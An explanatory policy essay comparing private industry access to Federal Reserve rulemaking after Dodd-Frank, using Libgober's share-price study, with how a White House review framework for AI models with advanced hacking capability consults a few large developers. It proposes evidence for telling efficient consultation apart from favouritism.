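Finance offers some of the best evidence on private access to regulators. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to write dozens of new regulations. The Fed told its staff to record their meetings with outsiders and posted the records online. Libgober (2020) collected 904 of these records for *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* and asked whether the companies that got meetings also got better rules.

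He used share prices to measure the benefit. If a proposed rule is better for a company than investors expected, its shares should rise soon after the announcement. Libgober found the exact time of announcement for 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones. He then compared companies that had met staff before a proposal with similar competitors that had not lobbied on that rule. He matched them by market value, political spending and the number of lawyers in senior positions, among other things. Because some shares move much more than others, he adjusted each price change:

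standardised return = percentage change in price ÷ (usual change per minute × √minutes)

Half an hour after a proposal came out, shares in companies that had met staff had risen by about half of a typical half-hour movement. Shares in their closest competitors also rose, but by about a quarter of a typical movement less. For a share that usually moves 0.05% a minute, a quarter of a typical hourly movement is about 0.1%, or roughly $50 million for a company worth $50 billion. Across all the companies that had met staff, this difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion.

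Public comments seemed to help less. When final rules came out, companies that had commented did almost exactly as well as their closest competitors that had not. *Lobbying with Lawyers*, a study from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, attributes $7 billion in excess returns to banks' participation in Federal Reserve rulemaking, but it compares banks that commented with non-participants in general, not just close competitors. Similar banks may benefit from the same change whether or not they asked for it, which could explain much of the difference between the two findings.

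Libgober attributes this to meetings with the staff who write a rule taking place before those staff have settled on an approach. In 2010, for example, Federal Reserve staff working on debit card fees decided early on to cap them and proposed a limit of 12 cents per transaction. The proposal drew 11,000 comments, and several Federal Reserve governors were uneasy about setting prices. The final rule still capped the fees, but at about 21 cents.

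The study does not prove that the meetings caused the gains. Companies may ask for meetings when they have the most at stake, or those that ask may be better than their competitors at adapting to new rules. Libgober cautions that the results are averages and that companies that lobbied sometimes lost ground to their competitors. His study covers only publicly traded companies and about a third of the Federal Reserve's regulations. But it may also underestimate the value of meetings, because a company that doesn't attend can still benefit from a concession that a competitor wins.

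Newcomers can also benefit from access. PayPal lobbied on the debit card rule, and the Federal Reserve decided that companies like PayPal did not run debit card networks, so they escaped limits that applied to Visa and Mastercard. But newcomers first have to get a meeting, and large banks got far more meetings on Dodd-Frank rules than small banks did, according to earlier research by Kimberly Krawiec that Libgober cites. Public interest groups got fewer still.

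The Federal Reserve held private meetings before publishing a proposal that anyone could challenge, while the White House held only private meetings. Adding a public stage would not give everyone equal influence. Waggoner, Yackee and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory inequality*, studied more than 260,000 comments on Dodd-Frank rules and found that wealthier organisations took part more often and were more successful in changing the text. But organisations with little money can still comment without the invitation they would need to attend a White House meeting.

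### Reasons to keep the circle small

Most AI companies today probably don't build models that need a review, and Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Supporters of sharing the rules with only a few companies can therefore argue that briefing 200 companies so that five can take part would waste everyone's time. But the executive order's threshold depends on a model's hacking skill, not its developer's size, so a company like Alder, which trains a specialised model to find software flaws, might reach it before a much larger company that makes chatbots.

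Officials could brief such a company when its model nears the threshold, but only if they knew about the model in time. Alder needs to know about the review before it promises customers a date, yet it has little reason to tell the NSA about a half-trained model that may never qualify. Officials could fix much of this by publishing a short notice in which they name the office developers should contact and promise a briefing within, say, ten days.

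The best argument for talking to the leading companies early is that they have trained these models and know things officials need to know, such as whether a test will fit into 30 days or how to store a model securely. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants a "flexible" framework that encourages companies to share information. He told a conference in August that formal regulation would become obsolete within 48 hours, NDTV Profit reported. Even if he is right, officials could avoid a slow legal procedure by publishing a voluntary framework, which everyone could read, and revising it whenever they like.

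### Telling consultation from favouritism

Efficient consultation and favouritism can look the same from the outside because officials talk mostly to big companies in both cases. Records of what happened next would help tell them apart.

| Evidence | Suggests efficient consultation | Suggests favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' edits to the draft | Officials accepted changes that help any developer, such as clearer instructions | Officials accepted changes that help only the companies that proposed them |
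| Requests from unbriefed developers | Officials brief them quickly and on the same terms | Officials ignore them or reply after the launch date |
| Length of reviews | Similar models take about as long, whoever made them | Smaller companies wait longer for similar models |
| Trusted partners | Those chosen protect many people or important systems | Those chosen are mainly the developers' biggest customers |

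None of these signs would be conclusive alone. If reviews of large companies' models took 12 days on average and reviews of small companies' models took 28, officials might be favouring the large companies, or the small ones might be sending incomplete files. An investigator would have to compare similar models with equally complete files. Libgober's method would have limited use because most small AI developers have no publicly traded shares.

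The separate White House Accord may provide some evidence. Its six signers are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all except SpaceX appear in press accounts of the August briefing. The signers must set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. If they publish a draft and smaller developers can comment, the standards will be less likely to suit only the signers.

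The administration has promised to listen to more people on AI policy in general. Its new Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the start of February after consulting consumers, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring. Those groups could give much better advice on the review if they had read the framework. Officials could also publish records of their meetings with AI companies, as the Federal Reserve did, without revealing any test questions.
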